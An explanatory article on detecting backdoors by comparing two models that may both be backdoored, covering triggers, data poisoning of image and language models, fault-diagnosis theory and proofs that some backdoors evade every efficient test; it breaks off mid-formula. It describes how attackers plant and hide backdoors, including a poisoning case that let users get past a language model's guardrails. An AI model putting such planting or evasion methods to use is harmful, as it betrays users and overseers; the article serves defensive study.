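# Detecting backdoors by comparing two models when both may be backdoored

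## What a backdoor is and how a reference model can carry one too

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input carries a trigger, which the attacker chose in advance. Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, illustrate this with a face-recognition system and photographs of Bruce Lee and Rowan Atkinson. The system turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for similar inputs. It accepts two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are less than 0.25 apart. Two photographs of Atkinson are 0.12 apart, two of Lee are 0.09 apart, and Lee and Atkinson are 1.32 apart, so the system correctly tells the two men apart. When Lee's photograph carries the trigger, a checkerboard pattern,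 its distance from Atkinson's drops to 0.19 and the system accepts Lee as Atkinson. Without the backdoor, the checkerboard would barely change this distance.

Ordinary testing would miss this backdoor. A tester can run thousands of unmarked photographs through the system and get good results, because none of them shows Bruce Lee with a checkerboard. But suppose the tester also runs every photograph through a second face-recognition model. If the second model is clean, it will still place the marked photograph near Lee, and the disagreement between the models will reveal the attack. However, the second model may have a backdoor too.

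### Trigger, target and two measurements

The trigger is the pattern, phrase or kind of input that activates the backdoor. The target is the output that the attacker wants when the trigger is present, in this case an embedding close to Atkinson's. For triggers that an attacker adds to an image, Unnervik and colleagues write the altered image as

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $p$ is a pattern of the same size, and $m$ is a mask that sets how much of the pattern shows at each pixel ($\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel). The pattern replaces the image where $m$ is 1, leaves it unchanged where $m$ is 0, and blends with it at values in between, as if a projector had cast the pattern onto a face. A backdoored model gives the normal output for $x$ and the attacker's target for $x'$.

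Besides pasted patches, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, lists triggers such as faint patterns spread over the whole image, geometric warps, and natural attributes such as glasses. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, mentions an attack on face recognition that used sunglasses and earrings. In text, a trigger can be a phrase, a random string or something much vaguer. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a coding model that writes exploitable bugs only when the surrounding code looks American. They add that an attacker could also require a second trigger, such as a particular company's name, to keep the backdoor dormant while the developer tests the model.

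Researchers usually report two numbers for a backdoored model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model outputs the attacker's target. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that it gets right. An attacker wants both to be high and can mostly achieve this. In experiments by Unnervik and colleagues, the face-recognition network FaceNet had a clean accuracy of about 86% without a backdoor and about 84% with one. Someone who receives only the backdoored version has no reason to find 84% suspicious. Unnervik and colleagues also measured accuracy on the victim and on the impersonator without the trigger, because they had seen networks score well on both usual measures while failing to recognise one of those two people at all.

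Some backdoors need only the trigger, so anyone who wears the right glasses is identified as Atkinson. Unnervik and colleagues call these all-to-one backdoors. Others, which they call one-to-one, also need a particular person, as in the Bruce Lee example. These are harder to discover by accident, since a stranger who happens to wear the glasses won't activate them, and they are also harder to search for. The dataset behind the FaceNet experiments contains 10,575 people, so a defender has 10,575 possible victims to try for an all-to-one backdoor, but about 112 million ordered pairs of impersonator and victim for a one-to-one backdoor.

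An attacker can easily plant either kind of backdoor, usually by poisoning the training data. For a one-to-one backdoor, the attacker copies the impersonator's training photographs, adds the trigger, relabels the copies as the victim, and mixes them into the training data. Training then proceeds normally, and the model learns the false association along with the true ones. In the doctoral thesis *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (Unnervik, 2024), the poisoned copies made up less than 1% of the data. In "clean-label" attacks, every poisoned example keeps its correct label, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack, but these attacks typically need more poisoned examples.

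### Where an attacker can get in

Few organisations build a model from scratch. Unnervik describes a typical chain in which one institution collects face photographs from the web and labels them automatically, a second downloads them, trains a model and publishes it, and a third downloads the model, runs some performance tests and uses it. The third institution has not seen what the other two did. Unnervik and colleagues write that an attacker could exploit such a chain through the training data, outsourced training, a pretrained model from a third party, or an insider on the development team.

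An attacker can poison the data without access to the developer. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset on GitHub or Hugging Face and waits for someone to train on it. According to Banerjee and Aarne, something similar has already happened. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. The developer's filters may remove the poison, but only a little has to get through. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

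A customer who supplies a clean dataset, specifies the architecture and rents the computing power can still receive a compromised model if a contractor does the training, because the contractor can poison the data. NIST notes that a party with this kind of access can also build the backdoor into the structure of the network.

A downloaded model may already contain a backdoor. Further training on clean data may not remove it, a risk that *Malice in Agentland* (2025) examines for AI agents. NIST describes backdoors designed specifically to survive such training. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) write that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can both lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports on a technique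 called Lazarus that implants a backdoor through small changes to a model, without retraining it.

Banerjee and Aarne ranked direct tampering with a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, as a lower priority. They reasoned that crude edits stand out against the checkpoints and error records that developers keep. That may well be true inside a large AI company, but someone who downloads only the finished file has neither.

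Insiders can plant a backdoor most easily because they can access the private data that companies use in the last stages of training, read the filters, and write poisoned examples that will pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than text from the open web.

The reference model, against which the defender compares the other model, can be backdoored in the same ways. The defender either needed data, computing power and staff to train it or downloaded it. In the method of Unnervik and colleagues, "reference" means only that the model's embeddings stay unchanged, while the probe model's embeddings are converted to match. The name does not imply that the model is clean, and the two models can swap roles. If both models share a poisoned dataset or a base model, they could even have the same backdoor.

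The defender can sometimes train a clean reference model in-house, but this is expensive. Unnervik reports that training Llama-2 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, took 1.72 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 800 processors running for three months. An organisation that can afford this, and can also vouch for its data and staff, has less need of somebody else's model. A small clean model would cost far less, but Unnervik and colleagues observe that the worse model of a pair limits how well the pair performs.

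### Inspecting a model before use, or checking it during use

Defenders can look for a backdoor at two times. One is offline inspection, which means examining the model before anyone relies on it, without knowing the trigger. The inspector can take as long as needed before deciding whether the model should be used. But because the attacker isn't there to reveal the trigger, the inspector has to find an input that activates the backdoor, or some trace of it inside the model. Many inspection methods narrow the search by assuming a certain kind of trigger. NIST warns that they generally assume a fixed pattern, but some triggers change with the input.

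A run-time check compares the models' outputs on each input as it arrives in use. The defender doesn't have to search for the trigger, because anyone who exploits the backdoor has to present it. The check can also work on a model that a supplier offers only as an online service, provided the service returns the outputs that the comparison needs. However, the defender has to run both models for as long as the system is in service, and the check never certifies that there is no backdoor, since even a year without an alarm may mean only that nobody has used it yet. The check can also make errors. A miss is a triggered input that activates a backdoor without being flagged, and a false alarm is a flagged input that activates no backdoor.

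A detector needs a baseline for normal behaviour, and the easiest way to get one is to assume that some data or model is clean. Seven of the ten earlier detectors that Unnervik and colleagues compare need data or models that the defender already knows to be clean. STRIP, a run-time check, blends each incoming image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction changes as much as it should. MNTD trains many small models, some clean and some backdoored, and then trains a classifier to tell them apart. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call access to a clean set of held-back examples "a standard assumption in the literature".

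How reasonable this is depends on what the defender assumes to be clean. A few thousand photographs without the trigger are easy to get, particularly if the defender takes them personally. Assuming a clean model is much more demanding, because the defender would have to know that the model is clean, which is the problem the detector was meant to solve. Comparing two suspect models removes the need for a clean model but still requires some form of clean data. Unnervik's thesis lists the pairing method as needing no clean data, while the paper lists clean data as required. The paper's table seems the safer guide, because the method uses ordinary face photographs both to fit the conversion between the two models and to set the alarm threshold.

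### Five cases

Unnervik points out that two backdoors can differ in the impersonator, the victim or the trigger. It is simplest to count the impersonator as part of the trigger, so that a checkerboard on Bruce Lee and the same checkerboard on someone else are different triggers. A pair of models then falls into one of five cases:

1. Neither model has a backdoor.
2. One model has a backdoor and the other does not. The checkerboard turns Lee into Atkinson in one model and does nothing in the other.
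3. Both models have backdoors, with different triggers. One responds to Lee with the checkerboard and the other to Lee in a certain pair of glasses, whether or not the targets are the same.
4. Both models have backdoors with the same trigger but different targets. The checkerboard turns Lee into Atkinson in one model and into a third man in the other.
5. Both models have matching backdoors, with the same trigger and the same target. The checkerboard turns Lee into Atkinson in both.

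Cases 3 and 4 both involve differing backdoors. When a model has several backdoors, the pair belongs in case 5 if even one of them matches a backdoor in the other model. Case 5 is the difficult case, and the defender does not know which case applies.

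## What agreement and disagreement between two models can prove

Whether a comparison exposes a backdoor depends on the input as well as on the pair of models. Suppose for now that models A and B are otherwise accurate, so they agree on every photograph that activates no backdoor. Suppose also that each backdoor works whenever its trigger is present. In case 1, where neither model has a backdoor, they agree on every photograph. In the other four cases, the result depends on what Bruce Lee is wearing or carrying.

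| Case | Photograph | Model A's output | Model B's output | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Only A has a backdoor | Lee with checkerboard | Atkinson | Lee | Disagree |
| 3. Different triggers | Lee with checkerboard | Atkinson | Lee | Disagree |
| 3. Different triggers | Lee with glasses | Lee | Atkinson | Disagree |
| 4. Same trigger, different targets | Lee with checkerboard | Atkinson | A third man | Disagree |
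| 5. Matching backdoors | Lee with checkerboard | Atkinson | Atkinson | Agree |

In case 3 both models are backdoored, but checkerboards don't trigger B's backdoor, so B recognises Lee with a checkerboard just as a clean model would. Likewise, A recognises Lee in the glasses. The defender can therefore use a backdoored second model, as long as the same input doesn't fool both models in the same way. In case 4 the models still disagree, because they give different wrong answers.

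In case 5, both models report Atkinson, just as they would for a genuine photograph of Atkinson, so the comparison gives no warning. Unnervik and colleagues argue that pairing makes an attack much harder because the attacker has to get the exact same backdoor into both models.

### When differing backdoors agree

The cases are less distinct than the table suggests. In case 3, both backdoors have Atkinson as their target. If Lee wears the glasses and carries the checkerboard in the same photograph, he activates both backdoors, and both models classify him as Atkinson. An attacker who knows both triggers can therefore evade the comparison without planting the same trigger in both models. Strictly speaking, these backdoors match, because the checkerboard and glasses together form a trigger that produces the same target in both models.

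If the triggers are a patch and a pair of glasses, someone has to deliberately put both in the same input to activate both backdoors. Vaguer triggers could occur together by accident. For example, if one coding model writes bugs when the code looks American and another writes bugs when the code handles payments, American payment software activates both backdoors. The models still disagree unless they write the same bug.

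The chance that two backdoored models give the same wrong answer also depends on the number of possible answers. Suppose that the same trigger makes both models misclassify an input, and that each attacker picked a target at random from the wrong answers. With $K$ possible answers, $K-1$ are wrong, so the two targets coincide with probability $1/(K-1)$. For the 10,575 people in the dataset behind the FaceNet experiments, that is about one in 10,000. For a task with ten classes, it is one in nine. For a yes-or-no task, the targets always coincide because there is only one wrong answer. For example, two malware scanners that both misjudge a malicious file must both call it harmless. Attackers don't pick targets at random, which can make agreement more likely. Two people who separately want to enter the same building might both choose to impersonate its director.

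Real backdoors sometimes fail, which helps the defender in case 5. If two matching backdoors each work on 95% of triggered photographs and fail independently, exactly one of them works on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of those photographs. The models disagree on these, so an attacker who needs many attempts will probably set off an alarm. But the backdoors may well fail on the same photographs, for example when the trigger is badly lit, and disagreements would then be rarer.

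### Which model is at fault

Engineers have a similar problem with computers that contain many processors, any of which may be faulty. One solution is to give two processors the same task and compare their results. Duarte, Ziwich and Albini (2011), in *A Survey of Comparison-Based System-Level Diagnosis*, trace the theory of this method to Malek (1980) and to Chwa and Hakimi (1981). Both versions assume that two good units always produce the same output, and that a good unit and a faulty one never do. They differ about what happens when both units are faulty:

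| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Malek | Chwa and Hakimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Match | Match |
| Good | Faulty | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Faulty | Faulty | Mismatch | Match or mismatch |

To apply this to backdoors, we have to define a "faulty" model as one whose backdoor is active on the given input. Malek's assumptions then fit the first four cases, apart from the exceptions above. Chwa and Hakimi's assumptions also allow for matching backdoors.

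Under Malek's assumptions, a match proves that both units are good. Under Chwa and Hakimi's, it proves only that both are good or both are faulty. Under either set of assumptions, a mismatch proves that at least one unit is faulty. Swapping the two units would still give a mismatch, so no rule that uses only this result can tell which one is at fault. Repeating the comparison doesn't help, because it gives the same result. Unnervik and colleagues describe this ambiguity and the computation needed to run two models as the most important limitations of their method.

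*Optimal fault diagnosis in comparison models* (Pelc, 1992) treats detecting a fault and locating it as separate problems. According to Duarte and colleagues, Pelc's results show that detection is possible in Malek's version even if every unit is faulty, but requires at least one good unit in Chwa and Hakimi's version. For a pair of models, this is the difference between case 4 and case 5.

A defender who has more than the result of the comparison can often tell which model is wrong. After a run-time alarm, a guard can look at the photograph, see Bruce Lee, and conclude that the model that output Atkinson was wrong. This is easy with faces but much harder with tasks whose results people can't readily check. Another way is to use a unit already known to be good. In *A generalized model for distributed comparison-based system-level diagnosis*, Albini, Duarte and Ziwich present an algorithm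 that marks both units as undefined after a mismatch, then compares each with a good unit. Similarly, Unnervik and colleagues note that if the defender trusts one model of the pair, a detected backdoor must be in the other.

A defender without a trusted unit needs more suspect units. Thulasiraman and Su, in *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors*, call a system "t-diagnosable" if the comparison results identify every faulty unit whenever there are at most $t$ of them. The number of units required depends on how faulty units behave when compared with each other.

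Under Malek's assumptions, two units match only if both are good. A defender who compares every pair among $N$ units, at most $t$ of them faulty, will find a match if at least two are good. Every unit that disagrees with the matching pair is then faulty, so $t+2$ units are enough. With only $t+1$, there might be a single good unit, and the defender couldn't identify it because every unit would disagree with all the others. Duarte and colleagues give the same limit in terms of $N$: at most $N-2$ units can be faulty.

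Under Chwa and Hakimi's assumptions, the faulty units may all agree on the same wrong answer. With $2t$ units, $t$ good ones could agree on one answer and $t$ faulty ones on another, and the comparison results would be identical if the groups were reversed. With $2t+1$ units, at most $t$ are faulty and at least $t+1$ are good. The good units all agree, so they form the largest group. Duarte and colleagues state the equivalent condition $t < N/2$ for $N$ units.

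| Faulty units to identify | Units needed, Malek | Units needed, Chwa and Hakimi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |

Three models are thus enough to identify one whose backdoor is active, but a majority vote fails if two of them have matching backdoors. When Lee appears with the checkerboard, those two classify him as Atkinson and the clean model classifies him as Lee. The vote admits him as Atkinson and wrongly flags the only clean model as backdoored. The defender would do better to treat any disagreement among the three as an alarm, since the clean model's differing output still shows that something is wrong.

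Duarte and colleagues also describe an intermediate version by Fuhrman and Nussbaumer (1996), with one limit, $f_1$, on the number of faulty units and another, $f_2$, on how many of them can give the same wrong result. If the defender can compare every pair, the number of units needed works out as

$$N \geq f_1 + f_2 + 1$$

because the good units, of which there are at least $N - f_1$, must outnumber the largest possible group of faulty units that agree. Setting $f_2 = 1$ gives Malek's $t+2$, and setting $f_2 = f_1$ gives Chwa and Hakimi's $2t+1$. This seems the most useful version for backdoors, because a defender may have some idea of how many models share a dataset or a base model. If up to three models might have active backdoors but no more than two of them come from the same source, six models are enough, provided that backdoors from separate sources don't happen to match.

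Comparing two models proves less than comparing two processors. In a later extension by Maeng and Malek, a faulty unit gives wrong results on every task, so one comparison is enough to test it. A backdoored model gives correct results on almost every input, so even under Malek's favourable assumptions, a match clears the two models only for that input, and they may disagree on the next one. The assumption that good units always agree is also unrealistic for models, because two clean models trained on different data make different ordinary mistakes.

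### What the disagreement rate measures

Suppose that every input has one right answer. If two models give different answers, at least one must be wrong. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the models' error rates on some collection of inputs, and let $d$ be the share of those inputs on which they disagree. Then

$$d \leq e_A + e_B$$

If the models disagree on 3% of inputs, their error rates add up to at least 3%, so at least one of them is wrong on 1.5% or more of inputs. The defender can work this out without knowing any correct answers.

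Agreement gives no such guarantee. The two error rates add up to the disagreement rate plus whatever the comparison fails to count:

$$e_A + e_B = d + 2s + u$$

Here $s$ is the share of inputs on which both models give the same wrong answer, and $u$ is the share on which they give different wrong answers. Each of these inputs produces two errors, but it counts as one disagreement if the wrong answers differ and as none if they match. When the models never disagree, $d$ and $u$ are zero, but $s$ can be anything up to 100%.

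With only two possible answers, $u$ is always zero, and the formula rearranges to

$$s = \frac{e_A + e_B}{2} - \frac{d}{2}$$

The chance that both models are wrong equals their average error rate minus half their disagreement rate. For example, if two malware scanners have an average error rate of 4% and disagree on 6% of files, they are both wrong on 1%. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) proves this formula, averaged over a set of models, and credits it to Lacasse and colleagues (2007). The paper uses the formula to bound the error of a majority vote, since unlabelled data are enough to measure the disagreement rate. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) warns that estimates of the disagreement rate converge slowly. The average error rate has to be obtained separately, because we can't calculate how often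 the two scanners fail together from the 6% alone.

These rates apply only to the collection of inputs the defender measured them on. If two models agree on 10,000 ordinary photographs chosen at random, the defender can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.03% of such photographs. A backdoor that works every time could still be present if only one such photograph in a million carries its trigger.

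When each input has only one correct answer, a disagreement proves that at least one model is wrong, but not that either has a backdoor. Two models with the clean FaceNet's accuracy of about 86% could disagree on up to 28% of ordinary photographs even if neither had a backdoor. A practical check therefore has to separate the disagreements that a backdoor causes from the ordinary ones, and it will sometimes get this wrong. In open-ended tasks, a disagreement does not even prove an error, because two language models can write different but equally good summaries of the same article.

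### Estimating error rates without the right answers

Medical researchers have long had to estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests without a perfect test to check them against. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) worked out when the results of several imperfect tests are enough to estimate their accuracy. Their counting argument also applies to models that give yes-or-no answers, such as malware scanners, with a malicious file in place of a patient with the disease.

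When everyone in a population takes two tests for the same disease, each person tests positive on both, only the first, only the second, or neither. The shares of people in these four groups add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent numbers. Those three numbers cannot determine the five unknowns, which are the share of people who have the disease and each test's false-positive and false-negative rates.

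The same test results can have very different explanations. Suppose that among 1,000 people, 128 are positive on both tests, 32 on only the first, 32 on only the second, and 808 on neither. If the tests err independently, these results could mean that 200 people are ill and each test detects 80% of them, with no false positives. They could also mean that about 127 are ill and each test detects all of them but gives a false positive for 3.8% of the healthy.

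Treating one of the tests as perfect is a flawed solution because it biases the estimated error rates of the other. Walter and Irwig make this point about the assumption that a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis, "at least relative to junior students". In the example above, suppose that the first explanation is true, so the second test never gives a false positive. An evaluator who takes the first test as perfect will count the 32 people who are positive on only the second test as false positives, although all of them are ill. Similarly, a defender who assumes that the reference model is clean will blame the other model for the reference model's errors.

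A third test can solve the problem. With $R$ tests there are $2^R - 1$ independent numbers and $2R + 1$ unknowns, so three tests give just enough, with seven of each. But the tests must be conditionally independent, meaning that among ill people, and separately among healthy people, an error by one test doesn't change the chance of an error by another. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

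They also found a way to use only two tests, by giving them to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are six independent numbers and six unknowns. They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a study in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from one at a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the false-negative rates were 3.4% for the Mantoux test and 3.1% for the newer Tine test. In the sanatorium study, Capobres and colleagues (1962) had estimated the same two false-negative rates directly, from 362 patients with culture-proven tuberculosis, and got similar rates of 3.0% and 3.3%.

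The calculation always has a second solution that fits the figures equally well, in which "ill" and "healthy" are swapped and each test is wrong wherever it was right. Hui and Walter rule this out by assuming that the standard test has some practical value. Recent work on machine-learning models makes similar assumptions. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, prove that their estimates approach the true accuracies as the amount of data grows, if the classifiers are independent in the standard sense. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) assumes that the classifiers are better than random.

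Backdoors can break both assumptions. If two of three models have matching backdoors, their errors on triggered inputs are far from independent. Both models are also far worse than random on those inputs, because the attacker designed them to be wrong. If someone applies the calculation to a batch of triggered inputs and assumes that most models are usually right, they will wrongly conclude that the third model is the bad one, as they would with a majority vote. Using two populations doesn't avoid this, because a backdoored model's error rate changes with the share of inputs in each batch that carry the trigger.

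Adding more models doesn't help unless the defender assumes something about how their errors are related. If any pattern of shared errors is possible, $R$ models give $2^R - 1$ measurements and $2(2^R - 1) + 1$ unknowns, which is always more than twice as many. Three models, for example, give seven measurements and 15 unknowns. The statistician Gustafson uses two imperfect classifications as an example of this kind of problem, and warns that simplifying a statistical model until the data can determine it may bring in dubious assumptions. Independent errors would be a dubious assumption for two models that someone may have attacked together.

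*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) estimates how accurate classifiers are by using logical constraints between several classification tasks, such as categories that exclude each other. If the classifiers' answers violate a constraint, at least one answer must be wrong. On four real datasets, the estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies. The same idea might expose some matching backdoors. If two face-recognition models identify a man of 25 as someone known to be 70, a separate model that estimates age could contradict both, unless the attacker had backdoored that model too. But the method also treats agreement as evidence that the classifiers are right, and matching backdoors make models agree on wrong answers.

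### What a common cause does to the evidence

Duarte and colleagues report an argument that two units will rarely be faulty at the same time if each is rarely faulty. This holds if the units fail for unrelated reasons, but Mitra and McCluskey point out in *Which Concurrent Error Detection Scheme to Choose?* that redundant hardware is subject to common-mode failures, in which one cause affects several copies together. Similarly, a poisoned dataset that two developers both download could backdoor both of their models.

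Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a common cause has planted matching backdoors in both models. Otherwise, each model independently has a 10% chance of a backdoor of its own, and these backdoors always differ from each other. The chance that model A has a backdoor is then

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.10 = 0.109$$

or 10.9%, and it is the same for B. Both models have backdoors with a probability of about 2%, of which the common cause accounts for half.

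Now the defender compares the models on a set of test inputs and finds no disagreement. Assume that the models make no ordinary errors, and that a differing backdoor always causes a disagreement if the tests include its trigger. If the tests include every trigger, there are only two ways to get silence. Either the common cause struck, with probability 0.01, or neither model has a backdoor, with probability 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.802. The chance that A has a backdoor is now

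$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.802} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2%. All of this comes from the common cause, because the tests have ruled out every differing backdoor.

If the tests include no trigger, the models agree whether or not they have backdoors, so their agreement provides no evidence and the chance stays at 10.9%. For a case between these extremes, suppose that each differing backdoor has a 50% chance of having its trigger among the tests.

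| Triggers in the tests | Chance of no disagreement | Chance that A has a backdoor, given no disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.9% |
| Each with a 50% chance | 90.3% | 6.3% |
| All | 81.2% | 1.2% |

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of test inputs. A defender who tests a million photographs without a trigger is still in the first row, while a single photograph with the right trigger can provide more evidence than all of them. In offline inspection, the defender can't tell which row applies. Some backdoors provably can't be detected by any feasible test.

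Better testing can't reduce the result below 1.2%, either. That minimum depends almost entirely on the probability of the common cause. It would be about 0.12% if that probability were 0.1%, and about 6% if it were 5%. Adding a third model exposed to the same common cause doesn't lower the minimum. If all three models agree on tests that include every trigger, the chance that A has a backdoor is about 1.4%, slightly higher than with two, because three models are less likely than two to agree unless they share a backdoor. To lower the minimum, the defender has to find models that are less likely to share a source. The 1% probability used here for the common cause is invented, and how often real programs and models fail together has to be measured.

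Disagreement between two models is much more informative about the pair than about either model alone. If the tests include every trigger and models A and B disagree, at least one certainly has a backdoor, but each has only about a 53% chance of having one. The chance that both do is 5%.

A run-time check does better because the attacker supplies the trigger. A has a 10.9% chance of having a backdoor, and one percentage point of that comes from the common cause. So if somebody exploits a backdoor in A, there is about a 9% chance that B has the same backdoor and agrees with A. In the other 91% of cases, the models disagree as soon as the attacker uses the trigger.

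## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found by testing

An offline comparison can expose a backdoor only if the tests include an input that activates it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can make such an input practically impossible to find. They imagine a bank that pays a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The contractor delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which he can use to alter a few unimportant details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. Nobody without the key can feasibly work out what to change.

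### What "undetectable" means

The proofs concern efficient testers. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, in a security parameter $n$, which is roughly the length of the attacker's secret. Let $h$ be a model from the ordinary training procedure and $\tilde{h}$ one from the attacker's. A tester $A$ examines one of them and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester,

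$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\right| \leq n^{-\omega(1)}$$

The right-hand side shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$, so the tester flags backdoored models hardly more often than clean ones.

A tester with query access can submit inputs and see the outputs, but can't look inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any classifier can carry a backdoor that such a tester can't detect. They also prove that even a tester who can query both the backdoored model and the original has only a negligible chance of finding an input on which they differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, as much of cryptography does. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The trigger works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce.

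In a simplified version of the construction, any given input has a $2^{-n}$ chance of activating the backdoor. If $n$ is 128, a tester who had tried a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have had about a one in a trillion chance of activating it.

A tester who can read the weights may notice that this model contains something odd, but still can't produce a triggered input. Goldwasser and colleagues give two other constructions that hide even the existence of a backdoor from someone with the weights. Both are for networks with a single hidden layer of random features, and each relies on a more specific assumption. One assumption is that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other is that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether random data vary more than they should along one hidden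 direction that involves only a few coordinates.

| What the tester has | What no efficient tester can do | Assumption | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access to the backdoored model and the original | Find an input on which they differ | One-way functions exist | Any classifier |
| The weights of that backdoored model as well | Find such an input, though the tester may see that there is a backdoor | One-way functions exist | Any classifier |
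| Weights and training data | Tell whether the model has a backdoor | Lattice problems are hard | One hidden layer, cosine units |
| Weights and training data | Tell whether the model has a backdoor | Sparse PCA is hard | One hidden layer, ReLU units |

In the last two rows, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A customer who verified that the contractor used the right data and algorithm would still receive a backdoored model.

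In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) remove the limit on the tester's computing power. The weights of their clean and backdoored networks have almost the same probability distribution, so even an unlimited tester can do little better than guess. The networks can be deep, but the first layer must be random and stay fixed during training. The backdoor is also of a different kind. It lets the attacker change an input a lot while barely changing the output. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the embedding of an altered picture of an ankle boot was much closer to the original's than the embedding of another ankle boot was. An unlimited tester could find such pairs by brute force, but clean networks of this design contain them too, so finding one would not show that a network is backdoored.

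### Why a clean reference model doesn't help offline

Suppose the defender has the best possible reference model, the original from before the attacker modified it. With a signature-type backdoor, the two models differ only on triggered inputs, which the defender can't find. Every feasible set of tests will therefore show complete agreement.

Comparing the backdoored model with a separately trained clean model works no better. On every input that the tester can find, the backdoored model answers exactly as the original would, so the original would have disagreed with the clean model in the same places. The guarantees that cover testers with the weights also rule out every efficient test, including training a clean model and comparing the two.

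If the reference model may also be backdoored, an offline comparison can't distinguish a pair of models with different backdoors of this kind from a clean pair. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the chance that model A has a backdoor therefore stays at 10.9%, no matter how many tests the models agree on.

The proofs show that such backdoors can exist, but not that attackers use them. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoned data leaves traces in the weights that a tester could find. Offline comparison may still catch a careless attacker, but a model that a capable attacker has handled could be backdoored even if the comparison finds nothing.

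### Sparse backdoors in ordinary image classifiers

The 2022 proofs about testers who have the weights use networks far simpler than those used in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extend the sparse PCA argument to pretrained image classifiers, including the widely used ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer.

A proof that testing cannot find a backdoor needs a clean model, or a distribution of clean models, that the tester cannot distinguish from the backdoored one. In the 2022 networks, the clean features were random numbers from a known distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution of a trained network's weights, so Choudhary and colleagues construct a reference by adding random noise to some of the original network's weights. The backdoored network has the same kind of noise plus the backdoor. If sparse PCA is hard, any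 efficient tester's advantage in telling the two apart shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider. The proof holds even if the tester knows the original weights, because both versions differ from the original by noise.

The noisy network counts as clean only if it classifies images as the original does. Choudhary and colleagues prove that it does for images that the original classifies by a wide enough margin. In their experiments, the two networks classified 97.2% to almost 100% of test images the same way.

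They then ran three existing detectors on nine combinations of architecture and dataset, with ten backdoored networks and ten noisy references for each. Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small change to the image that sends everything to one class. FeatureRE searches the network's internal features, and UNICORN searches both. Adding up the results over the nine combinations gives these rates:

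| Detector | Backdoored networks flagged (true positives) | Clean references flagged (false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 (33%) | 31 of 90 (34%) |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 (32%) | 28 of 90 (31%) |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 (31%) | 15 of 90 (17%) |

FeatureRE flagged nearly every network in three combinations and none in the other six. UNICORN did somewhat better than chance. Its best results were on ResNet-18 with house numbers, where it flagged nine of ten backdoored networks and four of ten references, and on the Vision Transformer with traffic signs, where it flagged five backdoored networks and no references. But all three detectors examine one network at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what a comparison with the original would have found.

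The published figures suggest that a defender with the original model could notice the attack on ResNet-18 from ordinary images. Its accuracy on the house numbers fell from 94.3% to 85.2% after the attack, while noise alone left it at 94.3%. The Vision Transformer would be harder to catch this way, since it lost at most 1.4 percentage points.

How can this be, if the theorem rules out every efficient test? The theorem describes what happens as layers get ever wider, and only if the backdoor is weak enough. Its strength $\theta$ is the variance that the backdoor adds along its hidden direction, divided by the variance of the noise. The proof needs $\theta$ to become small compared with

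$$k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{t}}$$

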